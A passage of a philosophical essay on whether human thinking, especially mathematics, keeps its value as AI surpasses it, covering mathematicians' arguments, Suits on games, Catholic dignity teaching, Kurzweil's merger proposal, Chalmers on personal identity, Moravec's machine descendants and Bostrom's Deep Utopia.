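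Believing in machine minds need not lead to a low view of people either. Kurzweil firmly believes in them, yet in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, he agreed that dismissing subjective experience as unreal or unimportant is wrong. Hofstadter had long been convinced that people might be machines, and he continued to revere the human soul. He was upset that the machinery might be simple. The first premise is therefore at best a tendency, which Weizenbaum and Lanier support with observations of their colleagues and of people using gadgets. Measuring it would require studying how people's view of persons changes as they come to believe in machine minds.

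Lanier's doubt about the Turing test is also somewhat less convincing now. Lean checks proofs without human judgement, so lowered human standards cannot explain why it accepts one. Lowered standards cannot explain the Eastman vote either, since the faculty had trained on human music. Lanier's claim that agents exist only in the imagination of their users does not fit programs that carry out a day's software work. His suspicion remains reasonable where people are the only judges. If someone decides that a chatbot is a good friend, the chatbot may have become a better companion, or the person may have come to expect less of friends.

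### Which kinds of worth are at stake

| Argument | What it can lower | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The standing of human minds as the only possible source of great works | The usefulness and final value of thinking |
| Need | Instrumental value, and usually price with it | Final value |
| Rank | Comparative standing, if machines count in the comparison or people stop noticing the skill | Instrumental and final value |
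| Priority | The final value of being first, and practice among people who wanted that | The value of working something out for oneself |
| Credit | The value of achievement for people who hand over the work | The achievements of people who do the work, and the usefulness of the result |
| Belief | Standing, price and practice, through changes in what people think of one another | Instrumental and final value |

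Only the arguments from priority and credit show a loss of final value, and each concerns only one part of it. If someone proves an old theorem unaided, the argument from credit doesn't apply to her, and the argument from priority shows only that her work lacks the value of novelty. None of the six arguments establishes whether her understanding is valuable enough to justify the effort.

Bad arguments can still do damage, because the price, standing and practice of human thought all depend partly on what people believe. A student might give up composing because she thinks EMI's success proved that music is shallow, even though it proved no such thing.

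## Arguments that human thought keeps its worth

Some writers argue that the point of proving theorems is to understand, and others that it is the activity itself, so a student still has a reason to prove them when machines do it better. Others argue that human thinking never needed to be the best to matter, or that nothing can matter to people unless they decide it does. Mathematicians wrote most of these defences, many of them in 2026, when AI had begun to do the part of their work they were proudest of.

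### Understanding

In 2010 the Fields medallist Bill Thurston answered an insecure undergraduate on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. The student had asked what an ordinary person could add to a subject made by people like Gauss and Euler, and wondered whether to serve as cannon fodder. Thurston replied: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He thought even Fermat's Last Theorem matters less for what it states than for the ideas people developed while trying to prove it.

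*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes a 1994 essay in which Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He wrote that measuring progress by the number of theorems was a bit like printing out the first 10,000 primes.

Mathematicians nevertheless gave their best jobs to the people who proved the hardest theorems. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, explains why this worked. Understanding is hard to measure, while a proof is right or wrong. As long as hardly anyone could solve a great problem without a new idea, a solution was good evidence of one. Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, says one of his own best theorems needed only a few pages of proof. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy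 to state. He later made his reputation by using one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and he calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who found the definitions.

A machine can now prove a theorem without helping anyone understand the idea behind it. The start-up Math Inc produced a 200,000-line Lean version of the sphere-packing work that won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. Bessis reports that it gives readers no intelligible way to approach the proof, so the maintainers of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, could not build on it.

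Benjamin Collas, who researches geometry and number theory at Kyoto University, describes mathematics as a loop. Mathematicians use what they understand to choose which questions and definitions to try. Investigating these produces theorems and proofs, which people read, teach and reuse until they understand more. He calls the theorems the "residue" of the work and the understanding its product. When machines produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians have more results but understand a smaller share of them.

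If Thurston was right, a machine's success can't make human understanding worthless, because nobody can understand something for someone else. Bessis points out that people still go to the gym although industrial robots are far stronger. He accepts that machines will probably surpass people in every kind of mathematical creativity, but expects people to still want to understand the world. Collas declines to say whether a machine could understand anything. His argument doesn't depend on the answer, because even if a machine understood prime numbers perfectly, a person puzzled by them would stay puzzled until the machine explained them.

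But it might explain them very well, which is a problem for the account. If the product of mathematics is human understanding, a machine that teaches could turn out to be the best producer, and mathematicians might no longer matter even though learners still would. For now, exposition is one of AI's weaker points. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, called the mathematics that OpenAI released in October "appallingly written". That is weak evidence about the future, because AI companies have put much more effort into getting proofs right than into making them readable. Collas has already used an AI model to draft and restructure the English of his essay.

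It therefore matters whether being taught gives a person the same good as finding out. One pupil notices that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16) and, after an afternoon's work, sees why: a square of dots grows by adding an L-shaped border. Turning a 3-by-3 square into a 4-by-4 one takes three dots along one side, three along another and one in the corner, which makes seven, the fourth odd number. Another pupil gets the same picture from a good teacher in two minutes. The taught pupil understands the rule as well as the one who found it. Both can explain it and adapt it to even numbers: each even number is one more than the odd number before it, so the first n of them add up to n² + n.

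The pupil who found it also practised searching. She had to guess that the sum was worth a look and drop ideas that led nowhere. Collas thinks people keep this sense of where to look only as long as they exercise it. She had the pleasure of discovery too. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow in India, says he enjoys discovering an idea for himself even when it is already known, though he is happier still when it seems new. He can feel the difference in the few papers he has written with substantial AI help.

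Just after what felt like his one stroke of genius, Bessis learned that his invention was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics. Two decades later, he still considers that moment the high point of his career because he valued the sudden flash of meaning and cared little about losing the claim to originality.

Teaching, then, can give people understanding but not the search for it. A machine need not take that search away. A tutor can offer a hint instead of the answer. Collas notes that a doctoral student can now test in an afternoon a hunch that would once have taken her months, and so learn sooner that she was asking the wrong question. Hart describes an older case from the study of groups, which are sets with a rule for combining their elements. In a paper from the late 1970s, mathematicians checked a property by hand for groups with up to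 12 elements and proved a theorem about a special case. A generation later, Hart and her students tested thousands of groups by computer, which gave them more to understand, and they proved more general results.

Daniel Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, expects something similar on a larger scale. He assumes that machines will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics, and argues that human understanding can still deepen, though he thinks it could stall if universities don't adapt. Charles-Albert Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, suggests one adaptation, that authors explain why they chose a problem and mark which steps of a proof could be strengthened and which could be used in other theories, so that readers can put the proof to use. The objection about teaching shows that human explainers may become dispensable, but it doesn't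 count against the claim that understanding things is good.

### The activity itself

The philosopher Bernard Suits went further and defended activities that produce nothing anybody needs. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. It has rules against the easiest way to reach that goal, such as carrying the ball there. The players accept the rules because they want the activity the rules make possible.

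By this definition, a mathematician working on an open problem in 2020 was not playing a game, since hard thinking was the most efficient method she had. If a model can now produce the proof in an hour, doing the same work unaided means turning down an easier method, so it has become a game.

Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need and people have already answered every scientific question, so nobody has anything to do except play games. His hero, the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence because it is what remains worth doing once the useful work is over. Suits would therefore not have called it a demotion for human thinking to become a game.

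In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that for a very long time his favourite activity was to sit with a blank sheet of paper and think about mathematical questions. He knows nothing quite like the feeling of exploring the unknown by thought alone, and he doubts that anybody would stay in the profession without enjoying the process. He argues that curiosity-driven science is good in itself, though he admits he is biased. Still, he doesn't propose banning AI from mathematics, and he thinks a field that cares about applications shouldn't ignore what machines discover.

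Many mathematicians will answer that Suits is offering them a hobby in place of the calling they had. Isabelle Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, writes in *Slow Maths* that for a long time she had "the ideal job", contributing a small part to a collective adventure that she believed would never end. She calls the use of AI "doping", a word from sport. Nobody accuses a surgeon of doping when she uses a better scanner, because the patient needs the operation to succeed and doesn't mind how. If AI is doping, then mathematics was already partly a contest. Gallagher might agree, since she complains that prizes and publication counts had turned it into a race.

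Pay is part of what separates a calling from a hobby, but Barak lists scientists who lived on patrons, private wealth or day jobs. Fermat was a lawyer, Newton worked at the Royal Mint and Lavoisier collected taxes. It would be odd to think less of Fermat's number theory because nobody paid him for it. But other people could not have got his results from a machine, and the word "hobby" hurts because it suggests that success would make no difference to anyone else.

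Much of pure mathematics may always have been pursued without regard to its usefulness. *Mathematicians need to act* mentions mathematicians who expect to become like artists and ask whether this would be so different, given that their usual work is already useless. Hart makes the comparison hopefully, saying that painting survived the camera and that photography freed painters to explore abstraction. But painters who made their living from portraits fared worse. A camera also still needs someone to decide where to point it, while a machine that chooses its own problems may not need anyone to direct it.

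Suits saw the difficulty himself. Near the end of the book, the grasshopper has a vision of his utopia collapsing. Its people find out that they have only been playing games and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. They start to persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again.

The best reply is that these people are mistaken about value. If every activity were worth doing only for the sake of another, the chain would never reach anything worth having, so some activities must be worth doing for their own sake. This doesn't prove that mathematics is one of them. To show that, a defender has to rely on the testimony of people like Barak and Sadhukhan, which is good evidence about them. But it can't reassure someone who enjoyed mathematics only because others were waiting for the answer, since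 that person really would have lost their calling.

People can also abandon an activity that is still worth doing. Thurston saw this happen early in his career, when he worked on foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers like the pages of a book. He proved dramatic theorems so fast that within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". He believed the subject still had interesting questions. He thought people stayed away because his papers were written in a forbidding style that assumed a background few readers had, and because there was little credit left for anyone else.

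In his later work Thurston mainly published definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish all the proofs he knew, so that others could find some of them. AI companies could show the same restraint, but they have less reason to. Hart suspects that they chose mathematics because solving its great problems impresses investors. In *The Branch and the Wish*, Nisheeth Vishnoi fears that machines may produce more and better results while the human activity that used to produce such results becomes harder to protect.

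### A Copernican view

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Terence Tao ask how people should think about their own minds if AI matches or exceeds experts "in all practical dimensions". They first reject three extreme answers, which they admit are close to straw men.

One response is to care only about technique. A mathematician can treat proof as manipulating symbols according to rules, and an artist can make whatever the client ordered. To them, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine did the work. But someone who thinks this way has little to say to a student who asks why she should bother, or which question she should study next.

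Other people believe the human intellect has a special essence that no machine could have, however well it performs. Klowden and Tao compare this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, which forces believers to retreat every time science advances. They also see a double standard in it, since people forgive one another for reaching the right answer by luck or rote memory but call a machine a parrot when it does the same.

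The remaining extreme view is that machines will completely replace human thought, and its strongest form adds that people should be glad to be rid of a tedious chore. Klowden and Tao fear that human abilities would then decay until nobody could monitor or understand the AI systems running civilization. This is a good reason for people to keep thinking, but it does not refute the prediction that machines will think better.

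Their own proposal borrows from astronomy, and they see a precedent for it in the survival of chess. People once believed that the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe. After astronomers showed that it is one planet among many, people still cared about it more than about Mars. Human intelligence used to have a similar central place among known minds. Now there are other "planets" of intelligence, and people can study them and work with them without arguing over which one deserves the centre.

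The Copernican analogy shows that a thing can lose its special rank and still matter to those who live with it. Jupiter has more than 300 times the mass of the Earth, and nobody values the Earth less for that. So the analogy could hold even if machines became far more intelligent than people.

The analogy with Copernicus supports people's attachment to their own thinking, but it gives no reason to expect that the thinking will stay useful. After Copernicus, the Earth was still the only place to grow food. If another planet had begun to deliver unlimited free wheat, farmland would have lost most of its price and much of its use, and learning that the Earth had never been the centre would not have comforted farmers. AI is more like that planet, because it can do work that people do by thinking.

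Klowden and Tao hope that human thought will keep its worth, because they expect human and artificial intelligence to have complementary strengths. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their supposition that machines match or beat experts in every practical respect. If that happened, people could still contribute where machine time was too expensive to use on every problem, but this would be a much weaker kind of partnership.

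They also assume that human and artificial intelligence are the same basic kind of thing. Astronomers had observations showing that the Earth resembles the other planets, but the corresponding claim about minds is disputed. Someone who considers conscious experience essential to thought will say that an AI model is more like a picture of a planet than a planet. Klowden and Tao remark that other planets would matter just as much to their own inhabitants, but nobody knows whether a machine's thinking matters to anyone inside the machine.

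### People as the source of value

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives people a central place as the judges of what is worth doing. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, he describes humans as the reference point, "not a runner being chased" (Braverman, 2026). He argues that AI can help to explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", a point he calls "categorical".

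The simplest version of the argument is that a machine cannot decide what matters to us, because that depends on what we value and nobody else can do our valuing for us. This is true, but only because of the words "to us". By the same reasoning, a machine cannot decide which song is your favourite. No conceivable advance in AI could refute the claim, so it is closer to a stipulation than to an argument about machines.

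It also protects very little. Suppose a model could predict, better than mathematicians themselves, which theorems they would consider important after studying them for ten years. The mathematicians would still have the last word, but they would probably just approve the model's predictions. The model could also shape their preferences by choosing what they read.

Braverman argues more convincingly that a community can be a credible reference point only when many of its members are actively doing the work. Someone who has never struggled with a problem can't easily judge whether a new definition helps with it. Collas similarly argues that if people only rated machines' output for interest and beauty, they would lose the taste they needed to do so. He concedes that machines may learn to choose good definitions. But a system that has learned to rank ideas applies existing standards, and a good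 new idea may lead to things that nobody yet knows how to appreciate.

This version depends on a claim that could turn out to be false. Some music critics judge performances well without playing an instrument, although they have usually listened to a lot of music. If reading machine proofs attentively trained people's taste just as well as finding proofs did, the argument would support having a community of readers but give no special reason to keep proving theorems.

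Braverman also assumes that people give mathematics its value rather than discover it there. Most theorems have no direct practical use, he says, and matter because people value them. Someone who believes that a theorem can be deep whether or not anybody admires it will reject this, and may add that a machine could become the better judge of depth. But if value does come only from people's choices, people could choose to give none to human thinking without being mistaken. Braverman shows that they are entitled to value it, but to explain why they should, he has to return to understanding, joy or some other good, and he is content to let mathematicians argue about which.

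It is also unclear who "us" refers to. Mathematicians can decide what they admire, but other people teach children, use mathematicians' results and pay many of their salaries. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, writes that mechanical reasoning will change what mathematics is, and that mathematicians must renegotiate this among themselves and with society.

### Moving the goalposts

Braverman calls moving the goalposts part of a mathematician's job. A critic could hear this as an admission that mathematicians valued theorems until machines could prove them, and only then said the point had always been understanding.

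In the spring of 2026, Bessis imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. In his scenario, mathematicians made profound and valid objections, but nobody listened because the mathematicians looked like sore losers. In December, Braverman mentioned an AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the original, as one of several recent results.

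The charge doesn't apply to Thurston, at least, since he made the case for understanding in 1994. Hart says she has lived by it for decades, and she is slightly amused by colleagues who discovered it only recently. In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds", and Hart thinks most people in mathematics departments still agreed with him twenty years ago.

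In *Only Anatevka*, Ethan Sussman (2026) responds to a petition in which his colleagues complained that when an AI model proves a result first, mathematicians working on it may be "forced to abruptly abort" their projects, whatever insights their approach might have brought. Sussman asks, "Forced by whom?" and argues that nobody would have to stop if mathematicians rewarded one another for insight. Something similar once happened to Bessis without AI. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that some young mathematician would work out the details. Afterwards he realized that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive to write it up.

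Some changes of standard are still legitimate. Suppose a teacher times her pupils over a mile to measure their fitness, and half of them turn up on electric bicycles. She can stop using the times without changing her mind about fitness. Proving hard theorems was a similar measure of understanding until machines made it possible to get a proof without understanding it. This defence is open to anyone who already cared about understanding, but not to a mathematician who cared about winning.

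Claims about intelligence need the same scrutiny. Klowden and Tao recall that people considered chess a good test of intelligence but largely abandoned the test after engines won by searching through possible moves. They may have learned that chess requires less intelligence than they had thought, or they may have disliked the result. One way to tell is to ask people in advance what a machine would have to do to change their minds.

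Braverman's defence is bolder. He writes that if someone invented alchemy at noon and the price of gold collapsed by dinner, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. This explains why mathematicians might stop giving jobs and prizes for proofs that anyone can buy. But gold would lose its value because it was no longer scarce. If scarcity is also what made proofs worth having, understanding will lose its worth too once machines can explain everything to everybody. People who think that understanding is good in itself should therefore prefer the teacher's defence to Braverman's.

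Sussman's complaint stands as long as departments keep counting theorems, and mathematicians could answer it most convincingly by changing what they reward. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose moving away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They want departments to judge people more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, and less by papers alone, which would reward what mathematicians say they value.

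### Dignity without performance

The Catholic Church holds that a person's worth has never depended on what they can do. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, warns against valuing people for the work they can perform. It bases their dignity on their creation in the image of God, and holds that they keep it even when they cannot use their abilities, as when they are unconscious. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". America Magazine's *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (2026) says that God's action gives humanity "an origin and a destination that no machine or model shares".

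On this view, people would keep their full dignity even if a machine outperformed everyone at everything. The view also avoids the "god of the gaps" problem, as long as it does not rest on a list of things machines cannot do. *Antiqua et nova* comes closer to such a list when it says that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. It also treats intelligence as an essential part of how people resemble God, so a truly intelligent machine could be difficult for it to explain. The note responds that human intelligence is more than the ability to complete tasks and belongs to a whole person, who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth.

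People who don't believe in God will not accept the foundation, but many of them accept a similar conclusion, that a newborn baby or a man with severe dementia matters no less than a professor. Anyone who agrees does not measure people's worth by their intellectual performance, and has no reason to start because a machine performs better.

The harder objection is that dignity belongs to persons, but the worry was about the worth of thinking. A mathematician keeps all of her dignity whether she never proves another theorem or works every day until she is ninety. The doctrine protects her against contempt, the protection Joseph Weizenbaum most wanted for people in an age of computers. But it can't help the thirteen-year-old who loves mathematics decide whether to spend her life on it. She needs to know whether understanding, or the search for it, is worth her time.

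## The proposal to merge with machines or live without needing to think

Some people expect machines to surpass unaided human thought and do not regard this as a loss. Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for people in a world with superhuman AI: extinction, isolation from the machines, life alongside them as inferiors, or integration with them. He thinks isolation would mean turning away from progress elsewhere, and that living as inferiors "threatens to greatly diminish the significance of our lives". He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

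### Joining brains to machines

Ray Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that people will merge with AI, which will stop being a competitor and become "an extension of ourselves". He expects that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will travel through the capillaries into the brain and wirelessly link its top layers to digital neurons in data centres. The digital part would at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045. People would then make the great discoveries of the future themselves, with bigger brains. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil describes chatbots as the latest in a line of tools that began when a hominid used a stick to reach a higher branch.

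His dates rely on his law of accelerating returns, but that law concerns the price of computing, and cheaper computing is not enough to put robots into capillaries.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) proposed intelligence amplification as an alternative to building AI. The term covers anything that improves people's access to information or to one another. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He thought amplification was probably the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. So far he has been wrong. AI models now prove famous conjectures, while mathematicians still usually amplify their own intelligence by working at a computer screen.

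Vinge also estimated how fast a direct link to the brain might be. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. Adding a fast channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be much harder, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the link.

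At 50 characters a line, the 200,000-line formal proof of the sphere-packing results contains about 80 million bits. The slow link would need nine days to deliver it and the fast one 80 seconds. But anyone with normal eyesight already has a fast link in the optic nerve, and nobody can take in a proof of that length in 80 seconds. The delay comes from understanding the proof, not receiving it. A faster link would therefore achieve little unless the digital neurons did some of the understanding in a way that made it the person's own.

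Researchers could test this by teaching an unfamiliar proof to people with a brain link to an AI and to others using the same AI on a screen, then asking both groups to explain the proof and adapt it. If the linked group did no better, the link would be little more than a convenient way to use a chatbot. Records for moving a cursor by thought don't show whether a link improves understanding.

If merging worked, it would preserve the instrumental value of human thought and people's standing relative to machines. It might not preserve the price of human thought, because whoever owned the digital neurons could charge rent for them. People who didn't merge would lose more standing than if nobody had, since they would rank below the merged people as well as the machines. One of Vinge's reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge agreed this was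 a danger. He thought a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified person, because humans evolved to compete ruthlessly.

### One part in a million

Suppose a mathematician called Dana has her brain linked to a system with a million times its capacity, and together they prove a theorem in an hour. If the work divides in proportion to capacity, her neurons do a millionth of it, which corresponds to 3.6 milliseconds of the hour. Kurzweil says neurons run at several hundred cycles per second, so her share is equivalent to about one cycle.

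The amount of processing is a poor measure of thought, so Dana's small share does not by itself show that Dana did nothing. That depends on what Dana's part does. A helmsman steers a ship while supplying almost none of the power that moves it. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, points out that people use tens of billions of neurons to do longhand arithmetic at about a digit a second.

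If Dana's brain only forms the wish for a proof and the system supplies it, she has achieved no more than Ana, who pasted a conjecture into a chatbot.

Her brain might instead choose the problem, judge which ideas look promising and stop the search when it goes wrong. Dana would then be directing the work, as Chloe did. But digital hardware runs at several billion cycles per second, so the system could take roughly ten million steps for each cycle of her neurons, too many for her to supervise. If the system had enough information about her, it might also predict most of her choices.

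There might also be no such division. The digital part could hold Dana's memories, form her intentions and have conscious thoughts in the same stream as those in her skull. She would then be the whole system, so she would be thinking in the ordinary sense. We credit Andrew Wiles with proving Fermat's Last Theorem without asking whether a particular cubic millimetre of his brain, roughly a millionth of the whole, proved it.

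In this last case the theorem is most clearly Dana's, but her original brain hardly matters. If it stopped working for an hour, the proof would probably still be finished on time. So Kurzweil's claim that future achievements will be ours depends on whether the enormous system is still the person who agreed to the procedure.

### Whether the person survives

Chalmers imagines a man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly what the removed tissue did. After 100 months, none of the biological brain is left. If no single replacement turns Dave into somebody else, the final Dave is the original Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say which replacement killed him, even if each step replaced only a single neuron.

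Chalmers argues in a similar way that Dave stays conscious. If Dave's consciousness vanished at one replacement, a single tiny component would make all the difference, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, he would still behave normally and insist that nothing had changed, so he would be badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that Dave's consciousness remains throughout.

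Scanning is more troubling. If a machine scans Dave's brain and builds a digital copy without harming him, the natural view is that Dave is still the original man, and it is hard to see how destroying that man would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers is inclined to think people could survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to undergo one. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual replacement. He reports a 2009 survey that asked professional philosophers about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards death.

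Even if Chalmers is right about Dave, his argument only partly supports merging. Dave's new circuits duplicate the old tissue, so he thinks just as he would have without them. Dana's additions are meant to change how she thinks. Her mind could also grow gradually, by 1 per cent at a time, but it would need about 1,390 steps to become a million times larger. At one step a month, that would take 116 years, and Kurzweil allows less than ten years. Each step looks harmless, but because her thinking changes, nobody can argue, as Chalmers does for Dave, that she must have survived because her thinking stayed the same.

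A defender of merging with machines can compare it to ordinary growth. A five-year-old becomes an adult whose thoughts she could not have followed, and her parents do not think she has died. Vinge believed that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, since one of fixed capacity would eventually resemble a repeating tape loop. But when the grown mind looks back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" He also expected such minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, in which case a theorem might not belong to any definite person.

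The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who radically enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, criticizes "patternism", the view that a person is the pattern of information processing in the brain. Kurzweil holds a version of this view. Schneider takes an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He wakes up in the scanner, still ill, while the android goes off to live his life. The two have the same pattern, but they can't both be Jake. Schneider concludes that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which rules out uploading as a way to survive.

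Dana never leaves her skull, so this argument does not apply to her, but Schneider's more general point does. Whether Dana survives depends on what a person is. If a person is a psychological pattern, the merger threatens Dana because it transforms that pattern. If a person is a living brain, Dana survives as long as her brain does, but the digital part is only a tool attached to her, and most of the proof is not hers. Kurzweil needs a theory on which a person can change enormously and the result is still their own. The comparison with growing up suggests that such a theory may exist, but he has not shown that it covers a millionfold change in a few years.

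Schneider is open to enhancement. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Horgan interviewed her about her views as a self-described transhumanist, someone who wants people to become more intelligent and live much longer.

Kurzweil has also worried about survival. In *Who am I?* (2002), he reasoned that a copy of him would not be him, so copying him and destroying the original would end him. Gradual replacement seemed to him "entirely equivalent", so it would end him as well. But the body constantly replaces its own matter, so by that reasoning he would already have ended many times. The mistake is probably to treat the two processes as equivalent. Sailors who replace a ship's planks one by one still have the same ship, but if they build a replica and burn the original, they arguably do not.

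Experiments on brain links are unlikely to settle whether a person would survive merging with a machine, because a survivor and a perfect impostor would give the same reports. Chalmers predicts that most people will believe in survival once they have friends with partly artificial brains. He may be right that they will, but their belief could still be false.

### Machines as children

Someone who does not expect to survive the change might still welcome what comes afterwards. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought people should see intelligent machines as their descendants. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argued that humans inherit information through both DNA and culture, and that culture, which already carries far more of it, could continue without biology once robots were fully intelligent. He called such machines "the children of our minds". They would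 spread through the universe while people stayed on Earth in a kind of nature preserve.

By 2000 Hans Moravec was writing that people should give intelligent machines, which he saw as humanity's children, every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute", after a comfortable retirement. When a journalist described this as humanity's demise, he replied, in a passage quoted by Elon University, that it would be no more an extinction than the arrival of a new generation.

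Moravec's view of machines as our children addresses the loss of comparative standing. People might be proud of machines that think better than they do, as a mother can be proud that her daughter is a better mathematician than she is. But the daughter's success does not make the mother's own work more useful or give her a new reason to do it. Moravec admitted that life might seem pointless to people who could only stare at their brilliant progeny and listen to discoveries explained in "baby-talk". For those people he proposed that a robot surgeon transfer their minds to a computer, one layer of brain at a time, so even he did not think that having such children would be enough for everyone.

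The comparison with children has other weaknesses. Moravec thought that robots might drive humans out of existence rather quickly, which children do not normally do to their parents. He expected machines to learn human skills and share human goals, yet he also wrote that the future belongs to "wild" intelligences beyond human control. If the machines care about little that people care about, their main resemblance to children will be that they came later. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) accepts that machines will diverge from people and argues that people must free their artificial descendants to choose what they become. Most parents accept that their children will diverge from them too, but they can let a child choose her own values without agreeing to disappear. If the machines are not conscious, nobody will be there to enjoy what humans leave them.

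### Living without being needed

Kurzweil expects that once machines have created abundance, "our main struggle will be for purpose and meaning". The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines that struggle in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what the point of human existence would then be.

Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still have practical reasons to do other things, such as exercising to stay healthy. Under deep redundancy, those reasons disappear as well. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots could keep a body fit while its owner sleeps, and brain editing could insert knowledge without any study. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental".

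Under shallow redundancy, the translator who works on medical leaflets by day and poems by night would lose her work on the leaflets, but she could still learn Hungarian in order to read its poets. Under deep redundancy she could have Hungarian installed overnight, so her only reason to study its grammar would be that she enjoyed it.

Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem. He proposes to solve it with a leisure culture, in which schools and society prepare people for the arts, conversation, games, nature and spiritual life instead of employment. He argues that several goods would remain even under deep redundancy. People could experience great pleasure and beauty, with minds enhanced to appreciate them fully. AI could also set them absorbing challenges, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose" and which resemble the games in Suits's utopia.

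Bostrom also thinks such lives could be meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Nobody could meet that standard if machines did everything better. Bostrom replies that a person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and asks why that is not enough. In his own theory, a meaningful life needs a purpose that covers the whole of it and extends beyond it, but the person need not produce anything good.

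Bostrom concedes that human thought would lose its price and almost all its instrumental value, and he does not try to defend people's standing relative to machines. He defends the final value of human life, which differs slightly from the final value of thinking. For example, a woman could spend her days enraptured by proofs that a machine shows her and never work anything out herself. Among the goods he lists, artificial purpose does the most to keep people practising difficult thought.

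Living for unnecessary goals may work better than it sounds. According to Kirkus Reviews, Bostrom observes that more people cheer a soccer goal than the eradication of a disease. Unnecessary goals can clearly excite people. But soccer fans also have families and jobs that need them, so their excitement does not show that anyone would be satisfied with unnecessary goals alone.

Deep redundancy may also be less complete than the examples suggest. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* reports that even parenting loses some of its point in the book, because an AI nanny could raise a child better. But if a boy wants his father to help him with a puzzle, a machine that explains it more clearly does not give him what he wants. Some aims include a particular person, and nobody else can fulfil them. Bostrom assumes that technology could change human desires too, so it could presumably remove the boy's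 desire for his father's help, but the father would have no reason to allow that.

Other critics doubt that a "solved world" is plausible. Chace argues that every problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones. Bostrom answers in the book that extreme cases are like a "philosophical particle accelerator", which breaks values into their components so that people can study them. A case can do that even if it is unlikely. He also says that civilization seems to be approaching a point where it must choose what future it wants. This stronger claim does depend on how plausible the case is.

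Hammerton's main criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Bostrom suggests immense pleasure might compensate for a shortage of meaning but does not explain how to weigh one against the other. Bostrom also does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. Hammerton suggests that Bostrom might say technical value theory was never the book's purpose. That would explain the omission, but readers would still need a way to weigh pleasure against meaning to decide whether such a life is worth wanting.

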